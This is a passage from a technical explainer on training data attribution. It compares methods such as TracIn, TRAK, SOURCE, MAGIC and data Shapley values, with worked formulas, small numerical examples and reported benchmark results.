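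The proof covers the worst case, and real learning algorithms are more predictable. Wang and colleagues also prove that Shapley values select the best set of a given size when the data contains exactly that many good examples, the rest are bad, and replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. Their experiments with logistic regression fit both results. On clean datasets, selecting by Shapley value was about as good as selecting at random and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset. Shapley values are therefore more useful for removing bad data than for choosing among good data, where overlap between examples matters more.

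### Costs and uses

The appropriate score depends on the decision it is meant to inform:

| Score | A, copy, B | Models to train | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 6 | At least one per example, and many more to average out noise | Predicting the effect of deleting one example |
| Subsampled influence, 70% | 3, 3, 6 | 2,000 to 4,000 in Feldman and Zhang's work | Finding strong links between individual examples |
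| Datamodel, 50% | 5, 5, 6 | 300,000 for CIFAR-10 | Predicting the effect of removing a group |
| Shapley value | 5, 5, 6 | Up to one per example for every sampled order | Dividing a total among contributors, as in some royalty proposals |
| Banzhaf value | 5, 5, 6 | A shared pool of models trained on random subsets | Ranking examples when training is noisy |

Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer models than Ilyas and colleagues because they looked only for large effects. An error of 0.03 matters little when the threshold is 0.15, but a datamodel adds up thousands of weights, and errors of that size would swamp the total.

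All these scores describe what a training procedure does on average, so they may not explain a quirk of a particular model. Repeated retraining is also infeasible at large scale, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) left Shapley and Banzhaf values out of *dattri*, their open-source attribution library. A more recent method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids retraining by computing values during a single training run.

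## Can comparing gradients replace retraining?

A datamodel needs thousands of training runs, whereas gradient comparison needs one, or at most a few dozen. A training step on one example also changes the loss on every other example, and gradient comparison uses the gradients to predict by how much.

A step on training example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on a query $q$ changes by its own gradient times this movement, so

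$$\text{fall in the loss on } q \approx \eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and the step on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$. When they are at right angles, the step barely changes that loss, and when they point in opposite directions, the step raises it.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these effects over a whole training run. The ideal version of their method, TracIn, measures the query's loss before and after every step on $z$ and sums the reductions. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

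The ideal version is impractical, because the query has to be known before training starts. Most training steps also use a batch of examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the measured change among them. The gradient formula solves both problems. A batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so each member has a definite share. The program can also calculate the gradients after training, from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way:

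$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\,\nabla L(z,\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_c)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the checkpoint and $\eta_c$ the learning rate at that stage. The formula treats $z$ as if training had visited it once at each checkpoint.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(2a+b-4)^2$ on the query, $\frac{1}{2}(a+2b-5)^2$ on training example 1, and $\frac{1}{2}(a+3)^2$ on training example 2. Training starts at $a=b=0$, and a later checkpoint has $a=b=1$.

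| Checkpoint | Query's gradient | Gradient of example 1 | Contribution | Gradient of example 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=b=0$ | (−8, −4) | (−5, −10) | 0.80 | (3, 0) | −0.24 |
| $a=b=1$ | (−2, −1) | (−2, −4) | 0.08 | (4, 0) | −0.08 |
| TracIn score | | | 0.88 | | −0.32 |

Example 1 helps the query and example 2 hurts it. The approximation is good at this step size. A step on example 1 from the starting point actually lowers the query's loss by 0.78, from 8 to 7.22. On a handwritten-digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps.

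Even when TracIn accounts for the training steps accurately, it doesn't predict what retraining would do. Unlike leave-one-out effects, TracIn gives credit to both copies of a duplicated page, because steps on both lowered the loss. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for finding relevant pages. But if one copy had been missing, the model would have made larger errors on the other and learned more from it. TracIn misses this compensation because it describes only the run that took place.

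### Examples with large gradients

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranking all the images by self-influence. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer points, another method described below. All three methods used only the network's last layer.

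This test favors methods that give high scores to unusual examples. TracIn's self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths, and a mislabeled image has a long gradient because the model keeps getting it wrong. Very long gradients make it harder to explain a particular prediction, because they can have large inner products with the gradients of many unrelated queries. When Garima and colleagues looked for training texts that opposed a prediction, they had to filter out misclassified ones to see a clear pattern.

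Length can cause a similar bias in language models. Summing the loss over the tokens in a passage tends to give longer passages larger gradients because they have more tokens. Averaging removes this advantage but can favor very short passages, whose few token gradients have less chance to cancel out.

The simplest remedy is to use cosine similarity, as TrackStar does. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), an outlier with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and ranks above a typical example with gradient (2, 0), which has an inner product of 2. Their cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1, so the typical example now ranks higher.

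Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, apply the same idea to influence functions. They look for the example that most changes the loss on the query for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole. If "change to the model" means movement of the parameters, the score is the influence divided by the length of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. If it means change in the model's predictions, the score is

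$$\frac{\text{influence of } z \text{ on } q}{\sqrt{\text{self-influence of } z}}$$

Barshan and colleagues used two methods to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary influence functions often repeated the same images, returning only 4,869 different ones, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. RelatIF returned about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93.

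Normalizing also discards information. Every example has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so the cosine version of self-influence cannot find mislabeled data, as Deng and colleagues point out. In a digit classifier, removing the images that RelatIF selected changed the parameters and the training losses about a tenth as much as removing those that influence functions selected. Park and colleagues found that a cosine version of TracIn predicted the results of retraining about as well as the original, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

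### Representer points

A network's last layer usually multiplies the features computed by earlier layers by a matrix of weights. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that if training penalizes the squared size of these weights and reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the output is exactly a sum of terms, one for each training example.

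Let $f_i$ be the features of training example $i$, $f_q$ those of the query, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. At a zero gradient, the pull of the penalty on the last-layer weights $W$ balances the pull of the training loss. Solving for $W$ gives a weighted sum of the training features, so

$$W f_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(f_i\cdot f_q), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\,\text{output}_i}$$

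An example contributes a lot if its features resemble the query's and the model still has a sizable error on it. Its contribution raises the score for a class if positive and lowers it if negative.

For instance, suppose two training examples each have one feature, with values 1 and 2, and their target outputs are 0 and 3. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = 0.25$, the best weight is 1. The errors are 1 and −1, so $\alpha_1 = -1$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$. For a query with feature 3, the output is 3, the sum of −3 from the first example and 6 from the second.

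But without the second example, the best weight is 0 and the output falls from 3 to 0, a change of 3 instead of 6. Removing an example changes the coefficients of the others, so dividing the output exactly among the examples does not give the effect of removing one.

The negative terms can still be informative. Yeh and colleagues examined a case where a network mistook an antelope for a deer. They found that many of the training images that lowered the "antelope" score showed an antelope beside another animal and were labeled as the other animal.

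The method's main weakness is that it treats the features as fixed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that influence functions, by contrast, can use the whole model. A training image may have helped the earlier layers learn to recognize fur, but that effect is already part of every $f_i$ and gets no separate credit. Feldman and Zhang had the same problem when retraining only the last layer revealed almost none of the memorized images. Most networks also stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the last layer has to be refitted first. In Yeh and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute and reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, but the refitted layer is not the one that made the original prediction.

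### TRAK step by step

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, also reduces a network to a simpler model, but one that includes the gradients of all its layers. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. **Choose the output.** If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, TRAK measures the log-odds, $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.2 when $p$ is 0.90 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99, so, like the margin in a datamodel, it does not level off. The training loss, $-\ln p$, becomes $\ln(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression.
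2. **Linearize the network.** Near the trained parameters, $f$ changes approximately in proportion to its gradient. Replacing the network with this linear approximation leaves a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients.
3. **Project the gradients.** Random projection shortens each one from millions of numbers to a vector $\phi$ of, typically, 4,000 to 20,000.
4. **Take one Newton step.** In logistic regression, a single Newton step from the trained parameters gives a good estimate of the effect of leaving out an example. In simplified form, the score is

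$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

5. **Average over several models.** Each one trains on a different random subset of the data. For tasks with many classes, TRAK then shrinks all the scores toward zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

The matrix $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of $z$. The factor $1-p_z$ reduces the scores of examples that the model already classifies confidently. The full Newton formula also includes a leverage correction and a weight for each example inside the matrix, but Park and colleagues left both out because they made little difference.

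TRAK differs from TracIn mainly in its inverse matrix, which gives less weight to a direction that many examples share, as in an influence function. Suppose two copies of an example both have the projected gradient (1, 0), a third example has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 0). The inner product with the query is 1 for each copy. In TRAK, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so each copy scores only 0.5 before multiplying by $1-p_z$.

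Averaging over several models reduces the effect of training randomness. Using a different subset of the data for each model also helps with redundant examples, because some models are trained on only one of two copies.

### How well TRAK predicts retraining

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on three image datasets and on a language task in which BERT judges whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Influence functions and TracIn took about as long as TRAK or longer, and had much lower scores. But the standard influence functions used only the last layer, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers, so better approximations such as EK-FAC could score higher.

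TRAK's predictions were still far from perfect. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.355 with 100 independently trained models. Taking 100 checkpoints from only five training runs required much less computation but lowered the LDS to 0.329. Park and colleagues also compared each method's scores for individual training images with the images' datamodel weights, using only images with nonzero weights. The rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

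Park and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing data. They trained a model to match images with captions, then removed the 400 training pairs, under 0.5% of the total, that each method selected as most supporting a given match. Retraining without the pairs TRAK selected lowered the match's similarity score by 0.36. Removing the pairs that the model represented as most similar lowered it by 0.11, and removing those TracIn selected had no significant effect.

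Deng and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions in the benchmark for their *dattri* library. For logistic regression, influence functions predicted retraining best, and TRAK needed about ten models to match them. For a small neural network, TRAK with 50 models had the highest LDS, but no method could predict the effect of removing one example. On larger networks for images, music and text, only TRAK scored clearly above chance, but the influence functions could not finish within the time and memory limits.

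### Why TRAK can be inaccurate and still useful

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step adds. They compared a training example's influence on an identical query with its influence on an unrelated one. In their model of the problem, its influence on the identical query is larger by a factor $S$, which grows with the size of the true parameters.

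Linearization can cause errors as large as the influence, so TRAK's values can be badly wrong and it can rank examples in the wrong order. But the errors are large only where the true influence is large, which leaves a gap of about $S$ between related and unrelated examples. The Newton step adds almost no further error.

Projection is riskier because it shrinks the scores of related examples more than those of unrelated ones. Reducing $d$ parameters to $k$ numbers multiplies related scores by about $k/d$ and unrelated scores by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If related examples score $S$ times as high as unrelated ones before projection, they score about $S\sqrt{k/d}$ times as high afterward. For example, if $S$ is 50 and the projection keeps one number for every 100 parameters, the ratio falls from 50 to about 5.

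Tong and colleagues checked this on a classifier with 200 parameters. They divided a low score for related examples (the 5th percentile) by a high score for unrelated ones (the 95th percentile). A ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlap:

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 numbers | 1.42 |
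| Projected to 100 numbers | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 numbers | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 numbers | 0.42 |

These results support using TRAK to shortlist influential examples, but not to rank the examples on that list or decide how much to pay for each. The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and most deep networks have more. Tong and colleagues saw similar behavior on CIFAR-10, but researchers still have to find out by experiment how large a projection a deep network needs.

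### Training an encoder to predict influence

Gradients take a lot of computation even when compressed. Text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, take much less, but similarity in meaning is a poor guide to influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces AirRep, a method that trains an embedding model on the results of retraining.

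They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on separate validation examples. They then trained a small, 30-million-parameter text encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a given query example. A subset's score gives more weight to examples that match the query strongly, whether they help or hurt, so unlike a plain sum, it can reflect some interactions within the subset.

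On four fine-tuning datasets that the encoder had not seen, the average LDS was:

| Method | LDS | Numbers stored per example |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.26 | 384 |
| LoGra | 0.18 | 18,432 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 18,432 |
| The same encoder before training | 0.08 | 384 |

Once trained, AirRep was also about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Without the special weighting, its LDS was 0.20, only slightly above LoGra's, so much of its lead comes from no longer assuming that individual effects add up. Adding a similar weighting to LoGra without any training helped only marginally.

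AirRep's training runs take computation up front. Sun and colleagues estimate that a version trained from scratch, with enough data to match a smaller version of LoGra, requires less total computation than LoGra after about 475,000 examples. One encoder can serve several models: the one trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked well for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But because the encoder reads only the text, it gives the same scores for every model, and those scores cannot be used to explain why two models behave differently. It may also miss kinds of influence that were absent from its training. AirRep was worse than the untrained encoder at matching unsafe queries with unsafe training examples, probably because its training data contained no harmful text. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning.

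### When only the final model is available

Without checkpoints, TracIn becomes a single inner product of gradients. Garima and colleagues warn that this can be noisy, because the gradients of well-learned examples are tiny by the end of training. On their digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. In CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint exposed more mislabeled deer and frogs, and a later one exposed more mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

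It is less clear that extra checkpoints help TracIn predict the results of retraining. Park and colleagues found that adding them hardly raised its LDS. For TRAK, several independently trained models matter more, and someone who has the training data can train substitute models.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how closely these substitutes must resemble the target, the image network ResNet-9. TRAK's LDS was 0.32 with substitutes of the same design, 0.28 with versions a quarter of the size, and 0.10 with ResNet-18, a larger network of a somewhat different design. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, presumably because two models can give the same answers and still have different gradients.

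Zhang and colleagues found that TRAK gives useful results even with gradients from models that had never seen the data. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, TRAK scored 0.18 with gradients from the original GPT-2 and 0.16 with gradients from the fine-tuned model. Even randomly initialized networks gave scores better than chance. Much of what TRAK measures must therefore come from the data and the network's design rather than from what a particular model has learned. The LDS doesn't measure how much is lost by missing what that model learned, because it tests predictions about newly trained models rather than the model the user wants to explain.

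## How does the order of training change an example's influence?

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of training steps, but later steps can erase much of what an earlier step did. Influence functions use only the finished model, so they give two copies of a page the same score even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last.

### How later steps wear down an effect

Suppose a model has one parameter, the training loss has a curvature of 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. An extra example early in the run shifts the parameter by $\delta$. At the next step, this shift raises the gradient by $2\delta$, so the step moves the parameter back by $0.1 \times 2\delta$, leaving $0.8\delta$. Each later step also multiplies the shift by 0.8. After ten steps, about 11% of it remains.

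In a nearly flat direction, with a curvature of 0.01, about 99% of the shift would remain after ten steps. If the loss curves downward, each step multiplies the shift by a factor greater than 1, so the shift grows.

With many parameters, the factor for step $k$ becomes a matrix, $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Suppose that example $z$ is one of $B$ examples in the batch at step $t$, and that training ends with parameters $\theta_T$. Leaving $z$ out of that step changes the final loss on query $q$ by approximately

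$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

From right to left, the example's gradient gives the initial shift, each matrix carries the shift through one later step, and the query's gradient converts the final shift into a change in loss. If training uses $z$ several times, the effects add up. This approach is called unrolled differentiation because it treats the whole run as one calculation and differentiates through it. Unlike an influence function, it does not require training to reach a minimum.

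### Retracing every step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used this formula to estimate what they call SGD-influence. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of training in small batches.) They compare the actual run with one that uses the same starting parameters and batches but leaves out one example's gradient.

The method saves the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch at every training step. It then works backward from the last step, updating a vector $u$ that starts as the query's gradient. At each step, it scores the examples in the batch by the inner product of their gradients with $u$, then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta Hu$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. One backward pass scores every training example for one query, using Hessian-vector products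 rather than the full Hessian.

Hara and colleagues tested the method on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to repeat the run without each one. For a network with two layers of eight units, the average rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.45 and 0.75 on three datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. (These are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than Spearman's.)

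The main obstacle is memory. Saving the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter model at each of 10,000 steps would take 40 terabytes, at four bytes per parameter. Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last pass through the data, which found harmful training images about as well as retracing the whole run. But this cannot measure the effect of examples that appear only early in training. The largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

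### Dividing training into segments

Bae and colleagues avoid saving every step by dividing the run into a few segments. Their method, SOURCE, assumes that the average gradient, average Hessian and learning rate are constant within each segment, so the product of many different matrices becomes one matrix raised to a power.

For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, consider a direction with curvature $\sigma$. Where an influence function would multiply an example's gradient by $1/\sigma$, SOURCE multiplies it by

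$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

to find the shift at the end of the segment. A later segment of the same kind multiplies that shift by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, SOURCE and the influence function both give 0.5 for a curvature of 2. For a curvature of 0.01, SOURCE gives 9.5 and the influence function gives 100. The influence function is too high because it assumes that training continues to the minimum, which takes more than 100 steps in such a flat direction. After another 100 steps, almost none of the shift in the steep direction remains, but 90% of the shift in the flat direction does.

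The formula also explains why damping helps, because it behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is 0.1 here. A damped influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of training determines how much damping to use.

Bae and colleagues used three segments and six checkpoints in most of their tests. SOURCE generally had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK or influence functions with EK-FAC. It had a clear advantage on networks trained for only three passes through the data, and on networks trained on one dataset and then another, since influence functions cannot separate two stages of training.

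SOURCE takes roughly the computation of EK-FAC influence functions multiplied by the number of checkpoints. It averages over an example's possible positions within a segment, so it can distinguish data from early and late in training, but not data from consecutive steps.

### One vector for each example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the individual steps but do most of the calculation without the query. Only the first gradient in the unrolled formula depends on the query. The remaining terms combine into one vector per training example, called its data value embedding. Once these vectors are stored, each training example can be scored for a new query by taking the inner product of its vector and the query's gradient.

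The program computes the vectors backward from the last step. It approximates each batch's Hessian by adding up the outer product of each example's gradient $g$ with itself, so a later example reduces an earlier one's effect only if their gradients are not at right angles. If the learning rate is 0.1 and $g \cdot g = 2$, a later copy with the same gradient multiplies the earlier example's effect by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, the same factor as in the one-parameter case. An early passage about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence only if few similar passages follow it.

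Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection. With gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers, the vectors took up 171 gigabytes, about the same as LoGra's stored gradients. The program processed 668 examples per second, compared with LoGra's 42, because it reused gradients saved during training. This speedup isn't available to someone who has only the finished model.

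### The wrong optimizer

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Both keep running averages of the gradient and its square, and use them to scale each parameter's step. An example can therefore affect later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters, but SGD-influence and data value embeddings don't account for the effect through the averages.

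Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They left single examples out of single steps, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the results with two estimates. One assumed SGD, and the other followed AdamW's actual updates. The table shows some of the rank correlations:

| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Following AdamW |
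|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the estimates were still poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from replacing each step with a linear approximation, which gets worse as the steps get larger. These errors accumulate until the end of training, so the estimates are least accurate for examples from early in a long run.

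### Which stage of pretraining matters most?

In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found three phases of influence on the final model, after adjusting for the learning rate. Influence was exceptionally high for examples in a very short opening phase, low during a long middle phase, and then rose gradually until the end of training. They attribute this pattern to gradients that are large at first but shrink quickly, so later training does little to reduce the earliest effects. Examples from the middle are followed by many similar examples and lose more of their influence.

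These estimates treat Adam as SGD, and Deng and colleagues found such estimates least reliable in the opening phase of training. However, a separate experiment gives some evidence that this phase matters. When Wang and colleagues chose training batches carefully only during the opening phase, less than 4% of the run, they got about half the benefit of doing so throughout.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked a different question: how far does each example move the model toward its final parameters? If the current parameters are $\theta$, the final ones are $\theta^*$ and a step changes them by $d$, the squared distance to the final parameters falls by

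$$2d\cdot(\theta^*-\theta)-\|d\|^2$$

For instance, if $\theta$ is (0, 0), $\theta^*$ is (4, 0) and the step is (1, 1), the squared distance falls from 16 to 10. The formula gives the same reduction, $8 - 2 = 6$. Nishida and colleagues divide this reduction among the examples in the batch, again treating the optimizer as SGD.

This measure was applied to 18 training runs of Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of examples that pushed the model away from its final parameters stayed around 0–1% for most of the first 70,000 steps, then rose to 8–10% by the end. Literature examples were more closely aligned with the final parameters early in training, and science and technology examples were more closely aligned later. This shift was broadly consistent across the 18 runs.

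The middle of training is thus the most important stage by this measure and the least important by Wang and colleagues' measure. Both results can be right, because an example from the middle may move the model a long way toward its final parameters yet have little lasting influence if similar examples later would have moved it there anyway. On the smallest model, the new measure's checkpoint-based estimates matched exact values less closely early in training (rank correlation 0.59) than late (0.95).

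### REPLAY and MAGIC

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly instead of approximating it. It first changes the question slightly. If $f(w)$ is the output of a single training run with data weights $w$, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(w)$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\right] = \left(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}[f(w)]$$

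The second part comes from random differences between runs, and no attribution method can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom instead make it zero by fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice in training. The question is then how this particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how such models turn out on average.

The program then works backward through training:

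1. Compute how the measured output changes with the final state of the run, which includes the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages.
2. Load the state and batch from one step earlier. Compute how the weight of each example in the batch affected the output through this step.
3. Convert the derivative with respect to the later state into one with respect to the earlier state.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's effects.

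The result is a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. The calculation is exact for Adam because the state includes the optimizer's averages.

It still needs every intermediate state of training, in reverse order. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues solve this problem in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) with the REPLAY algorithm, which they developed to choose training data and other settings by gradient descent. Because training is now deterministic, the program can recreate any state by restarting from an earlier one.

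For a run of 1,000 steps, the program could save every hundredth state. It would then go back to step 900 and rerun the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state. Then it would rerun the last ten steps, saving every state, and work backward through them. It would delete those ten states and move on to the ten steps before. The program holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and the total computation is about four training runs.

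An exact derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning the derivative changes little when the data weights change slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives derivatives that are infinite or useless. They test for smoothness by training three times: with the original data weights, with a small change to them, and with twice that change. If doubling the change roughly doubles its effect on the output, training is smooth in that direction.

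If training is not smooth, someone has to modify it before using MAGIC, which can take considerable work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps, and that data may be unusually influential.

### How accurate is MAGIC?

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained with all other choices fixed. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the best earlier method scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the right size, which the LDS does not measure.

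The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, because people usually judge them by how well they predict an average over many runs. But a near-perfect score shows that when the random choices in training are fixed, the effects of removing a small part of the training data are almost entirely predictable.

MAGIC predicts the effects of larger removals less accurately because it still extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. In a later test on CIFAR-10, its LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. MAGIC can also miss the combined effect of duplicates, such as the two encyclopedia pages about Warsaw.

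The main practical limitation is that every query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs. But 1,000 queries would take about 250 hours, while the other two methods would need hardly more computation than for one query.

### Sharing passes among queries

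Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their influence scores. The method runs a limited number of backward passes on different combinations of queries, then estimates each query's scores by combining the results into the closest match. Finding that match requires an additional forward calculation for each backward pass.

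They offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the scores, so queries with large scores matter most. SPELL gives every query equal importance, which suits the LDS. For 500 queries, with 1% of the data removed, the average LDS was:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
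| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. Its score is still well above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for earlier methods on CIFAR-10, though the experiments are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, 100 passes of MAGE reproduced the full table of scores with an error of only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. The total error can therefore be small even when estimates are poor for the many queries whose scores are small.

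### Valuing data during the run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids the backward pass by measuring effects during training. At each step, it uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in the query's loss among the examples in the batch. An example's value is the sum of its shares over the whole run.

The simplest version assumes that the effects of the examples in a batch add up, so each example's share is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the query's gradient, as in TracIn. A more accurate version includes the curvature of the query's loss and splits the interaction between any two examples equally between them.

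Suppose the loss on the query is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-4)^2$ and a batch contains two copies of an example. With a learning rate of 0.25, each copy alone would move $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and together they move it to 2. The loss falls from 8 to 2, a drop of 6. The simple version gives each copy 4, for a total of 8, which is too high. The version with curvature gives each copy 3, for the correct total of 6.

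Software can compute these inner products during ordinary training without forming each example's full gradient. For a small GPT-2 model trained on the Pile, training ran at nearly normal speed with the simple version and at about half speed with the more accurate one. The main practical restriction is that the user must choose the queries before training begins.

In-Run Data Shapley also ignores how later steps change an example's effect. Suppose the two copies appear in consecutive steps instead, and each has the same loss as the query. The first step moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss by 3.5. The second moves it to 1.75 and lowers the loss by about 2.0. The first copy therefore gets much more credit, although removing either copy would leave $\theta$ at 1.

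## How can we tell whether an attribution is right?

One check is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. But retraining on the same data also changes the behavior, so it isn't clear what the prediction should match.

### Training randomness

In the error formula that Ilyas and Engstrom use, a better attribution method can reduce the gap between the prediction and the average retrained model, but not the variance between runs. Suppose the loss on a query averages 1.00 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and averages 1.02 when a certain page is removed from the training data. A method that predicts this new average exactly will still miss a typical run by about 0.10, five times the effect of the page.

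Averaging reduces the noise slowly, so measuring this effect with a typical error of 0.01 would take about 200 runs with the page and 200 without. Using the same random choices with and without an example can help. *LoRIF* describes a test on a small GPT-2 model and 1,024 training passages, in which the compared models had the same starting parameters and batches. The test still took 2,550 runs to measure the effects of removing 50 passages, one at a time.

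*Position* (2026) notes that MAGIC, which fixes every random choice, measures a different effect from methods that reshuffle the data and retrain. Someone choosing data for the next training run needs the average effect across runs, while someone investigating a strange answer from a released model needs the effect in that model's own run.

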